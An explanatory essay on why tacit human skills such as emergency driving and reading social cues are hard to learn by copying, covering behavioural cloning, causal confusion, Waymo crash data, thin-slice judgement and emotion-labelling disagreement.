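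In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake. Human drivers cannot report these stages, although brain signals can sometimes reveal an intention to brake before the foot moves.

The simulated driver often changed its plan several times before the danger had passed. Other research suggests that people correct their course in a similar way. One study in the review by Bontje and colleagues found that steering was better described as a series of separate adjustments than as continuous control. Another found that the timing of drivers' corrections depended on how fast the error was growing.

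Schumann and colleagues adjusted their model by hand to match results for a braking car ahead and for Johnson's oncoming car. The model reproduced the usual link between time gap and reaction time, and it crashed in 82% of runs on the path where most people had crashed. It matched the timing of steering less well. When the oncoming car came only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

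The researchers then tested the model, without further adjustment, on a Canadian simulator experiment in which a car turned right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'. Like the drivers, the model usually avoided the other car if that car had first stopped at the junction, but often hit it if it had not. About a tenth of the people in the harder version crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not cover distraction.

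Removing accumulation from the model made it react much faster than people and avoid junction crashes that people had. Removing the assumption that others would follow the rules also prevented nearly all of those crashes. People probably make that assumption because driving would otherwise be impossibly cautious, but it can delay their reaction when someone breaks the rules. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate on Johnson's most dangerous path from 82% to 52%, so limited planning may explain some human crashes too.

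Removing epistemic value made almost no difference in these tests. The results are therefore better evidence for the model's limits on perception and planning than for active inference, since an ordinary planning program with the same limits might do as well. The results also come mostly from experiments, and only the strength of the model's braking was compared with recordings from real roads.

### Changing lanes without seeing

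Drivers also seem unaware of some of their own steering movements. To move into the left lane, a driver turns the wheel left, then has to turn it a similar amount to the right of centre to straighten the car. If the driver only centred the wheel after the first turn, the car would keep heading diagonally across the road. At 60 km/h, a car pointing 5 degrees off course drifts sideways at about 1.5 m/s and crosses a 3.5 m lane in less than two and a half seconds.

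In 2002, the psychologist Guy Wallis and colleagues reported that when people in a driving simulator changed lanes without seeing the road, they turned towards the new lane but never straightened up, so the simulated car went off the road. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, a thesis from Wallis's laboratory, describes these and later experiments. Drivers learned to complete the manoeuvre if they saw the result after each attempt. A glimpse of the road lasting no more than a tenth of a second was also enough, if it came at the right moment.

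Xu tested 12 people on a circular road, where they had to keep the wheel turned. This ruled out the possible explanation that drivers on a straight road let go of the wheel and allow it to centre itself. On average, they finished a lane change pointing about 1 degree off course when they could see the road and 41 degrees off when they could not.

Wallis and a colleague suggested that drivers mistakenly think turning the steering wheel slides the car sideways, when it actually changes the car's direction. In another experiment, people made almost the same movements when asked to show how they would steer to change lanes and to turn a corner. Xu and Wallis (2018) reported in *When flow is not enough* that showing drivers a pattern of movement without a normal view of the road did not correct the error.

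An earlier study, *Precognitive Control* (Godthelp, 1985), had seemed to show the opposite, because drivers still steered well when their view was briefly blocked during a lane change. But they saw the road again right afterwards, so they could have learned from their mistakes.

Xu's most important experiment took place in a real car. Xu first tested 41 people in a simulator and excluded 10 who could already make much of the return movement without seeing. Seventeen of the others then drove on a test track at about 45 km/h, while an experienced driver in the passenger seat worked the pedals. For half of the 20 lane changes, special glasses blocked their view. Xu measured the return movement with the ratio

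return ratio = (peak heading − final heading) / peak heading

where heading is the car's angle to the road. A ratio of 1 means that the driver fully straightened the car, and 0 means that they did not straighten it at all.

Without vision, these drivers had an average ratio of 0.16 in the simulator but 1.06 in the real car. When they went back to the simulator, the ratio fell to 0.31. In the car, their attempts varied widely, so they could not judge exactly how far to turn the wheel, but they no longer consistently left out the return movement.

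People can therefore demonstrate this skill without seeing the road if they can feel the car move. Xu thought the help most likely came from the sense of balance, though pressure from the seat may also have contributed. Wallis's earlier experiments in a moving simulator had not produced the same improvement, probably because a simulator cannot fully reproduce the forces in a real car. Anyone recording demonstrations for a machine could make a similar mistake by removing a cue that drivers use without knowing it, and would then record competent drivers steering off the road.

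### What drivers can put into words

After a near miss, a driver can usually say which car pulled out or braked, but not how fast its image was growing or how much evidence they needed before they braked. Many drivers soon forget the near miss altogether. In 2000, the psychologists Peter Chapman and Geoffrey Underwood estimated that people no longer reported roughly 80% of their near-accidents after a delay of up to two weeks.

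A driver's account of a decision can also include information that arrived after it. In one experiment covered by Bontje and colleagues, drivers decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car and then rated their confidence. A model in which evidence kept accumulating after the choice fitted the ratings best. A driver who says "I was sure I had time" may be partly describing what they saw after starting to turn.

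Drivers can say more about what to look out for. In a hazard perception test, people watch videos filmed from a driver's seat and press a button when they see a danger developing. Britain has used one in its driving theory test since 2002. Experienced drivers usually respond sooner than beginners, although not every study finds a difference. They also tend to look further ahead. For example, Xu cites evidence that on bends they spend longer looking at the distant part of the road, which helps them plan their path.

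Instructors can teach some of this by talking. In commentary training, learners say aloud as they drive what they can see, what might happen and what they plan to do about it. In a 2010 simulator experiment, the psychologist David Crundall and colleagues found that learners trained this way had fewer crashes and braked earlier for hazards than untrained learners. But later research by the same group found that giving a commentary during a hazard perception test slowed people's responses. An instructor can tell a learner to watch for feet under a parked van, but a learner still describing the feet when a child runs out may brake too late.

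## Can a machine learn to avoid crashes by copying drivers?

Behavioural cloning seems well suited to driving because drivers cannot say how they judge a closing gap, but sensors can record what was in front of them and how they responded. Ordinary traffic supplies hours of such examples. For each recorded situation *s*, the model assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to every possible action *a*. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over the actions the drivers took. This formula contains no term for crashes, so the model learns to avoid them only as far as the drivers' actions show how.

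The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that the roboticist Dean Pomerleau described in 1989. It followed a road using a camera and a laser range finder. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads, and a later one learned by watching a person drive. Pomerleau found that watching good driving wasn't enough, because a driver who stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back to it. He therefore also trained the later version on images shifted sideways, paired with the steering that would correct the shift.

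### Small errors add up

Suppose a model makes *T* decisions on a drive, and in situations like the recorded ones it makes a mistake with probability ε. If a mistake had no effect on what came next, the model would make about *T*ε of them. But a car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb meets a view of the road that the human driver never had. The model has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, every later decision is wrong too. There are *T* chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to *T* decisions, so

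extra cost ≤ *T*²ε

where a bad decision costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks really are this unforgiving.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. With one mistake per 10,000 decisions, *T*²ε is 36 and *T*ε is 0.06. The first figure is equivalent to 3.6 seconds of bad driving every minute, and the second to one bad decision about every 17 minutes. Real driving usually goes better than the worst case, since a small drift within a lane rarely ruins the rest of the trip.

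Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The model then trains on the original recordings and these corrective labels together, and the cycle repeats. The gap between the model's performance and the expert's is roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the gap if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can quickly put things right, *u* is small and the gap grows in proportion to *T*. When nobody could recover, as in the last second before a crash, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

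Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. A kart trained only to copy a human player's steering kept falling off, and more data did not help because the player's laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of corrections and never did after 15.

Corrective labels are harder to get for real cars. A half-trained model has to be allowed to get into dangerous situations, and a person then has to give the right steering for a car they are not controlling. People are not always good at this. When the drivers in Xu's simulator could not see the road during a lane change, they left out half the manoeuvre.

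### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also copy drivers accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It would match the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road it would never start braking, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. If the recordings did not show the dashboard, the model would have to learn from what the driver was reacting to, such as a pedestrian.

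The same problem can arise without a dashboard light, because the driver's previous action is just as good a clue. If a driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds, a program that repeats what the driver did a tenth of a second earlier is wrong only twice in 600 decisions, when the braking starts and when it stops. It scores 99.7%, but if it drove the car itself, it would never brake.

De Haan and colleagues showed the effect in simple control tasks and video games by giving models the previous action as an extra input. In Pong, this made a model better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The number of collisions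 varied a lot between runs, but the model given the path also did worse on distance and on how often someone had to intervene.

Waymo engineers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) explain in *ChauffeurNet* that a model given its past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples so the model had to find other clues. De Haan's team proposed a more general fix, which is to train a network to drive with many different combinations of inputs, then find the right combination by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the versions drive and scoring the results. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) argues that this approach had worked only in simplified settings with an obvious false clue added. It offers a method that aims to stop the model from relying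 on the previous action and needs no test driving.

This would be easier if drivers could list what they respond to, because engineers could then remove everything else from the machine's input. Drivers could certainly rule out the dashboard light as their reason for braking, but few could say that they braked because an image was growing.

### A few seconds of emergency

Recordings of everyday driving also contain very little emergency braking and steering, the skill that matters most here. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. If there were ten narrow escapes for each of these crashes, and every crash or escape involved three seconds of hard braking or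 steering, a million miles would contain about 45 emergencies, or a little over two minutes of evasive driving.

Bansal's team had about 60 days of continuous driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is roughly 29,000 miles, which on these assumptions would include about four seconds of evasive action. A log of 100,000 miles, or 5,000 hours, would contain about 13 seconds. The number of narrow escapes is a guess, but even with a hundred for every crash, the larger log would contain only about two minutes of evasive action.

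A fleet that recorded a billion miles would have more examples, about 37 hours under the original assumptions. Some would show drivers steering the wrong way or not reacting at all, so a developer would still have to decide which responses to copy.

### Adding mistakes and penalties

Bansal and colleagues tried to supply what their recordings lacked. Their model, ChauffeurNet, planned a path for the car using a simplified overhead map, with other road users drawn as boxes, rather than raw camera images. Copying alone, even from nearly 30 million examples, was not enough. On narrow streets, the model got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

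The team therefore took recorded paths, moved the middle of each by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth curve back to the original route. This taught the model to recover from errors that the drivers had never made. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which was useful because the real data contained no collisions. The team added a penalty whenever the model's planned position overlapped another object or left the road. For a random half of the examples, it trained the model only on the other goals, without copying the drivers.

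In 20 simulated tests that started with the car off course, the model that only copied drivers never recovered, while the full model always did. The full model hit a parked car in 10% of tests, compared with about half for the simpler versions. Behind a slow car, it did slightly worse than one of those versions and was sometimes too aggressive in trying to overtake. The full model also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, though Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

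The plain copier still predicted what human drivers would do next in ordinary recordings better than the full model did. A developer who compared only those scores would have picked the model that drove worse.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, another study from Waymo, combined it with copying. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained the model in simulation to maximise

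expected total reward + λ × average log π(*a* | *s*)

The second part is the copying formula from the start of this section, and λ sets how much it counts. The reward was a simple set of penalties. The model lost points when it came within a metre of another vehicle, and more the closer it got, with a similar penalty near the edge of the road. It learned everything else that makes driving look normal by copying.

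Lu's team tested four methods on ten-second scenes. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. These are the results for models trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes:

| Training method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Copying while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
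| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Adding the reward reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better copying method. Across all scenes it brought no improvement over that method, and the car made less progress, so some of the extra safety may have come from driving more timidly. The model trained on reward alone swerved and braked abruptly, and in one example it slowed in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind.

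The simulation was also unrealistic in an important way, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined model and found that in 15 of them, the car had left the recorded path and been hit by another vehicle whose driver might have braked in real life.

Some researchers have tried to get more out of each demonstration. In *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems Through Synchronized Human Behavior Data* (2024), Duan, Chang and colleagues found that adding drivers' gaze raised a score for simulated driving only from 50.63 to 51.29.

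Developers have since moved to much larger models. In late 2025, Waymo described a single foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) that underlies its driving software, its simulator and an automatic critic that checks for bad driving. Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These larger models still have the old problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent risk in imitation learning. Some researchers blame the shift to unfamiliar situations instead. Whichever explanation is right, each known fix has dealt with only one form of the problem, except for repeatedly asking an expert, which is laborious.

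### Do automated cars crash less?

Most of the public evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about how far theirs have travelled. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the type of crash:

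| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which a careful car cannot always prevent because another driver may hit it from behind. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but such crashes are so rare that the difference could be due to chance. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

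Waymo produced these figures about its own product, though it used legally required crash reports and a method from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent of those papers covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found similar reductions, including 92% for pedestrian injuries.

The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, is independent but smaller, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another car 91% less often, but that figure is based on two crashes, and its interval runs from 63% to 98%. The one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes were too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than people at avoiding either kind.

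### Which human drivers?

Comparing automated cars with human drivers is difficult because their crashes are reported differently. Waymo has had to report even light contact, while people often don't report crashes that injure someone. Waymo's method raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for missing reports. The IIHS researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless or supervised automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

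In San Francisco, estimates of the human crash rate differ by a factor of about five depending on the method. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and its own at 0.67, which is 90% lower. Teoh's team puts the human rate at 1.27 and Waymo's at 0.31, which is 76% lower. Waymo's figure for human drivers is higher partly because the company gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time.

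When minor crashes are included, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though its cars had not driven far there.

The comparisons have other limits. Both leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little without a human driver, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But this cannot explain why Waymo's airbag crashes were also down by 82%, since airbags inflate in empty cars too. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars. In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a former rival,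 dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise's driverless service ended.

Streetsblog's main complaint is that average human driving is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could beat it just because it is never impaired or distracted. Comparing a car with the average shows whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but not whether the car handles an emergency as well as a competent person would.

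Waymo has a separate benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The model draws on work by Engström and colleagues on surprise and reaction times. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in this state, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them and uses simulations instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the responding driver. In a 2022 comparison based on such reconstructions, the software avoided 75% of collisions as the responding driver, while the attentive human model avoided 62.5%.

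This lead is much narrower than the one over average drivers, and it comes from a small number of simulated crashes. It also depends on the company's own model of human behaviour. If the modelled driver reacts too slowly or gives up too easily, the software will look better than it is.

### The same result by another route

The crash figures show that an automated car can avoid collisions even though nobody has fully explained how people do it. But the figures reflect the whole service, including laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff who advise the car in unclear situations, so they don't show that copying drivers worked. The skill was learnable because a computer can detect a collision. Lu's reward needed only the distances to the nearest vehicle and the edge of the road, and a simulator could provide as many near misses as the researchers wanted.

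There is little reason for a machine trained this way to drive as people do. It can measure distance with a laser, so it does not have to estimate the time left before a collision from how fast an object's image grows. Some human limits are also not worth copying, such as the small number of plans that Schumann's simulated driver could consider.

A low crash rate is also weak evidence of how well a car reacts in the last few seconds before a collision. A car that keeps its distance and approaches junctions slowly will have fewer emergencies, however well or badly it would handle one. In the IIHS data, 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened while its car was stopped.

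To find out what ChauffeurNet was responding to, Bansal's team ran it through 20 simulated scenes twice, once with a stop sign and once without, then did the same with other vehicles. The model behaved correctly every time, so in those scenes it was reacting to the sign or the vehicle rather than to something that usually appears alongside it. The engineers could design this test because they already knew what should make a car stop.

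## How do people judge other people and their feelings at a glance?

No rule for judging people is as simple as stopping at a stop sign. Suppose a woman asks a colleague to swap shifts. He pauses, says "no, that's fine" in a flat voice and keeps looking at his screen, and she concludes that he minds. In a couple of seconds she has judged his mood, his sincerity and perhaps their relationship, even though he said the swap was fine.

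### Pauses, glances and tone of voice

Each cue in that exchange can matter on its own. In experiments by the communication researcher Felicia Roberts and colleagues, people listened to conversations in which someone agreed to a request. Listeners thought the person sounded less willing when a longer silence came before the reply. According to the brain-imaging study *Social brain responses to natural scene images of social interactions*, the direction in which people face helps to show whether they are interacting.

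*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) reviewed research on what people can tell from five minutes or less of someone's behaviour. Mothers of children with behaviour problems, for example, sounded less confident of controlling their children than other mothers did. Unhappy couples who were trying to act happy showed their unhappiness through their manner rather than their words. Trial judges who expected a defendant to be guilty likewise showed it through their manner. Ambady and Rosenthal thought that people often send and read such signals without realising it.

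Judgements based on the face alone had an average correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, compared with 0.36 for speech, 0.28 for the body and 0.26 for tone of voice, but these differences could be due to chance. Speech appeared to help in the three studies that directly compared people who saw the face and body with people who also heard speech. The overall correlation was lower with speech than without it (0.28 against 0.54), but those two figures came from different studies with different tasks.

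### How much can people tell from a glimpse?

Across 38 sets of results, these judgements had an average correlation of 0.39 with what the researchers took to be the truth. If half of a group of therapists are good and judges pick half as good, a correlation of 0.39 means the judges classify about 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For detecting lies, the average correlation was 0.31. Individual results ranged from 0.10 to 0.87. In one of the weakest, people could barely tell whether someone was talking to a boss, an equal or a subordinate.

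Watching for longer made little difference. The average correlation was 0.33 for samples under 30 seconds and 0.45 for samples of four to five minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, only a handful of studies used the longest samples, and the studies did not all involve the same kinds of judgment. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* made a fairer comparison by using shorter and longer parts of the same recordings. One minute of behaviour predicted other measures somewhat less well than five minutes did, though two minutes came close for five of the six behaviours studied.

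The figures in the 1992 review also flatter the individual judge. Ambady and Rosenthal defined accuracy as the match between the outcome and the judges' pooled ratings, and the median study had 37 judges. Averaging cancels out individual quirks. If *k* judges' ratings have an average correlation of ρ with one another, then

accuracy of one judge = accuracy of the group × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*)

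If 37 judges have a group accuracy of 0.39 and ρ is, say, 0.2, one judge's accuracy would be about 0.18. A developer who pays for a single label per clip may therefore get much less accurate data than they would expect from the research.

The most famous of these experiments is Ambady and Rosenthal's *Half a Minute* (1993), in which strangers rated 13 college teachers from very short silent clips. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, the strangers' ratings of qualities such as confidence and enthusiasm correlated above 0.70 with students' ratings after a whole term, and two-second clips worked as well as ten-second ones. With only 13 teachers, however, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.90.

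Students' ratings are also a questionable measure of teaching. A teacher who seems warm and confident may please students all term for the same reason they please strangers who see them for ten seconds, whether or not the students learn much. Ambady and Rosenthal acknowledged that most standards for checking social judgements have this weakness.

Newell and Shanks doubt that such feats show the power of the unconscious. The psychologist John Gottman could apparently use 15-minute videos of couples talking to predict which marriages would last, but only by inspecting the videos carefully for particular signs. When the journalist Malcolm Gladwell watched some of the videos and guessed, he did no better than chance.

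### Faces in a tenth of a second

People form similar impressions of faces very quickly, but this agreement doesn't show that the impressions are accurate. In 2006, the psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed students unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked how trustworthy, competent, likeable, aggressive or attractive each person looked. They compared the answers with those of people who had no time limit. The correlations between judgments made after 100 milliseconds and those made without a time limit ranged from 0.52 for competence and aggressiveness to 0.73 for trustworthiness. Seeing the faces for longer mainly made people more confident in their judgments.

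The experiment did not test whether trustworthy-looking people can be trusted, and there is good reason to doubt it. In 2014, Todorov and Jenny Porter found that ratings of different photographs of the same person could vary as much as ratings of different people. A person's honesty does not change from one photograph to the next, so some of those impressions must be wrong.

An impression can predict an outcome without being accurate. Todorov and colleagues found in 2005 that the candidate whose face looked more competent had won about 70% of recent US Senate races. Voters may have formed the same impression as the people in the experiment. A developer who treated agreement between annotators as proof of quality would accept these impressions as good data, whether or not they were accurate.

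### Why the cues are hard to name

People can seldom say what makes a face look trustworthy or competent. In Princeton University's *Snap judgments decide a face's character, psychologist finds* (2006), Todorov explained that researchers knew roughly what makes a face attractive but not which features make its owner seem competent. Two years later, Todorov and Nikolaas Oosterhof found part of the answer for trustworthiness by fitting a computer model of face shape to people's ratings, so nobody had to explain their judgments. Faces with no deliberate expression looked trustworthy if their shape slightly resembled a happy expression, and untrustworthy if it resembled an angry one.

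Cues are also hard to turn into rules because what each one means depends on the others. The woman in the opening example could say "he paused and wouldn't look at me", and she might be right that these cues showed his annoyance. But a machine that learned to read every pause and averted gaze as annoyance would misjudge a colleague who was busy or shy. Much of what people notice is also movement, such as how quickly a smile fades, and they have few words for it.

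The brain may process moving faces through a separate visual pathway. The standard account describes two visual pathways, one for recognising objects and another for locating and handling them. Pitcher and Ungerleider (2021) proposed a third in *Evidence for a Third Visual Pathway Specialized for Social Perception*. This pathway runs from the first visual areas, through an area that responds to motion, to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain. Parts of the sulcus respond more strongly to moving faces than to still ones, and it helps people interpret expressions, gaze and intentions.

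The best evidence from patients comes from *Double dissociation of dynamic and static face perception provides causal evidence* (Prabhakar, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 108 people with localised brain damage could name the emotions in photographs and 1.5-second video clips. Thirty-one had damage to the rear of the right sulcus but not to the face areas of the recognition pathway. They did poorly with the clips but normally with the photographs. Twelve patients with damage to those face areas but not to the rear of the sulcus showed the opposite pattern. Patients with damage to the sulcus alone could still tell which way things were moving, so they had not simply lost the ability to see motion.

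One patient with damage to the motion area on both sides of the brain could hardly judge the direction of movement, yet read moving faces normally. This complicates the proposed route, and Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that a short cut to the sulcus bypasses the motion area. In *Neuropsychological evidence of a third visual pathway specialized for social perception*, Pitcher (2025) welcomes the results but notes that damage in one place can disrupt a whole network. In *Third Visual Pathway, Anatomy, and Cognition across Species*, Weiner and Gomez (2021) accept the third pathway but argue that it differs between humans and monkeys and does more than social perception.

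People also struggle to describe still faces, so a separate pathway would not explain why they lack words for what they see. But the patients show that reading a photograph and reading a moving face are partly different abilities. A collection of labelled photographs would therefore miss some of what people do when they talk face to face.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

Developers could ask people to give reasons along with each judgement, but this can change the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of those who gave reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the others.

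In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons give too much weight to whatever comes to mind, and that people who rate many attributes start to see all the options as similar.

Most of the jam tasters tried all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have struggled to remember the tastes. Newell and Shanks point to a footnote about five people who gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove much. Students who disagree with experts about jam also may not be wrong.

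Because a changed preference is not necessarily a worse one, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured how satisfied people were with their choices later. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. The effect may extend to judgements of people. Ambady (2010) reported that people who had to think of reasons before rating teachers from brief clips were less accurate than people who did not.

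Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then asked some to describe the robber and others to list US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories. The difference was 4 points when people wrote their description straight after the video and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later.

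The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing. People who had struggled to describe the robber may have become more reluctant to choose anyone, rather than worse at remembering him. The replication can't rule this out, because every line-up included him.

Anyone collecting such data would do better to record each judgement before asking for reasons. Even then, annotators who know they will have to explain their next answer may start to prefer answers that are easy to explain.

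### Moral verdicts that outlast their reasons

People sometimes stick to a moral judgement after giving up their reasons for it. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed 30 students about acts that break a taboo but apparently hurt nobody. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for example by bringing up the contraception if a student mentioned birth defects. Many students abandoned one reason after another without changing their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

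Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for arguments to support them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers found reasons for their choice of stockings.

In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues replied that most people who condemned Julie and Mark did have reasons, which the interviewers had been too quick to dismiss. Many participants did not believe the relationship would turn out as harmlessly as the story claimed. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if the interviewer wants a further one. When Royzman's team accepted both as reasons, almost nobody still counted as dumbfounded.

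Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people may agree with a reason a researcher suggests even if they didn't base their judgement on it. They looked for people who mentioned harm unprompted, endorsed it as a reason and applied it consistently to other cases. Few people did all three, and the researchers again found dumbfounding. This standard is demanding, since someone can sincerely object to harm and still apply the principle inconsistently.

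The dispute matters for training because a model might learn the stated reason rather than the judgement. If it learned that actions are wrong only when they hurt someone, and accepted that no one in the story was hurt, it would approve of what Julie and Mark did, unlike most of the students.

### Reading feelings

People can usually say something about their own feelings, which makes feelings different from competence or honesty. The psychologist William Ickes used such reports to measure empathic accuracy, which is how well one person can tell what another is thinking and feeling. In his method, researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Someone else watches the same recording and guesses what the person wrote at each stop. Raters give each guess 0 points if it is essentially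 different from what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. The final score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

Strangers typically score about 20% on this test, and close friends about 30%. Low scores are understandable because test-takers must infer the content of a particular thought, which is harder than telling whether someone is upset. The test also relies on the people being judged to remember their thoughts and be willing to write them down.

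Other tests measure how well someone's judgments agree with other people's. In the widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people see photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for what each person is thinking or feeling. The photographs came from magazines. The test's developers chose the correct answers and checked them with a small panel of judges, but nobody asked the people in the photographs what they were thinking or feeling. A high score therefore shows that someone reads eyes as most other people do.

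In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. People scowl more often when they are angry than would happen by chance, but on average only about 30% of the time. They also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. If someone is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others, only 24% of that person's scowls happen during anger. Barrett's team also noted that many experiments exaggerate how much people agree on which emotion a face shows, because they use posed expressions and give people a short list of emotions to choose from.

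Faces are still informative. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the software had learned to name expressions from human raters' labels, and the videos did not show what anyone felt.

People may also be wrong about where they see an emotion. In 2012, Hillel Aviezer, Todorov and a colleague showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People could not tell winners from losers by the face alone, but they could by the body, with or without the face. Yet most people expected the face to be the useful part. An annotator who credits a player's face might therefore have got the right answer from her body, such as a clenched fist.

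### When annotators disagree about an emotion

Developers often ask several people to label the same face or sentence, and the labels frequently differ. For AffectNet, a 2017 collection of facial photographs from the web, two annotators labelled the same 36,000 images and agreed on 60.7% of them. In 2020, Google researchers published GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments. At least three people labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and three or more agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments.

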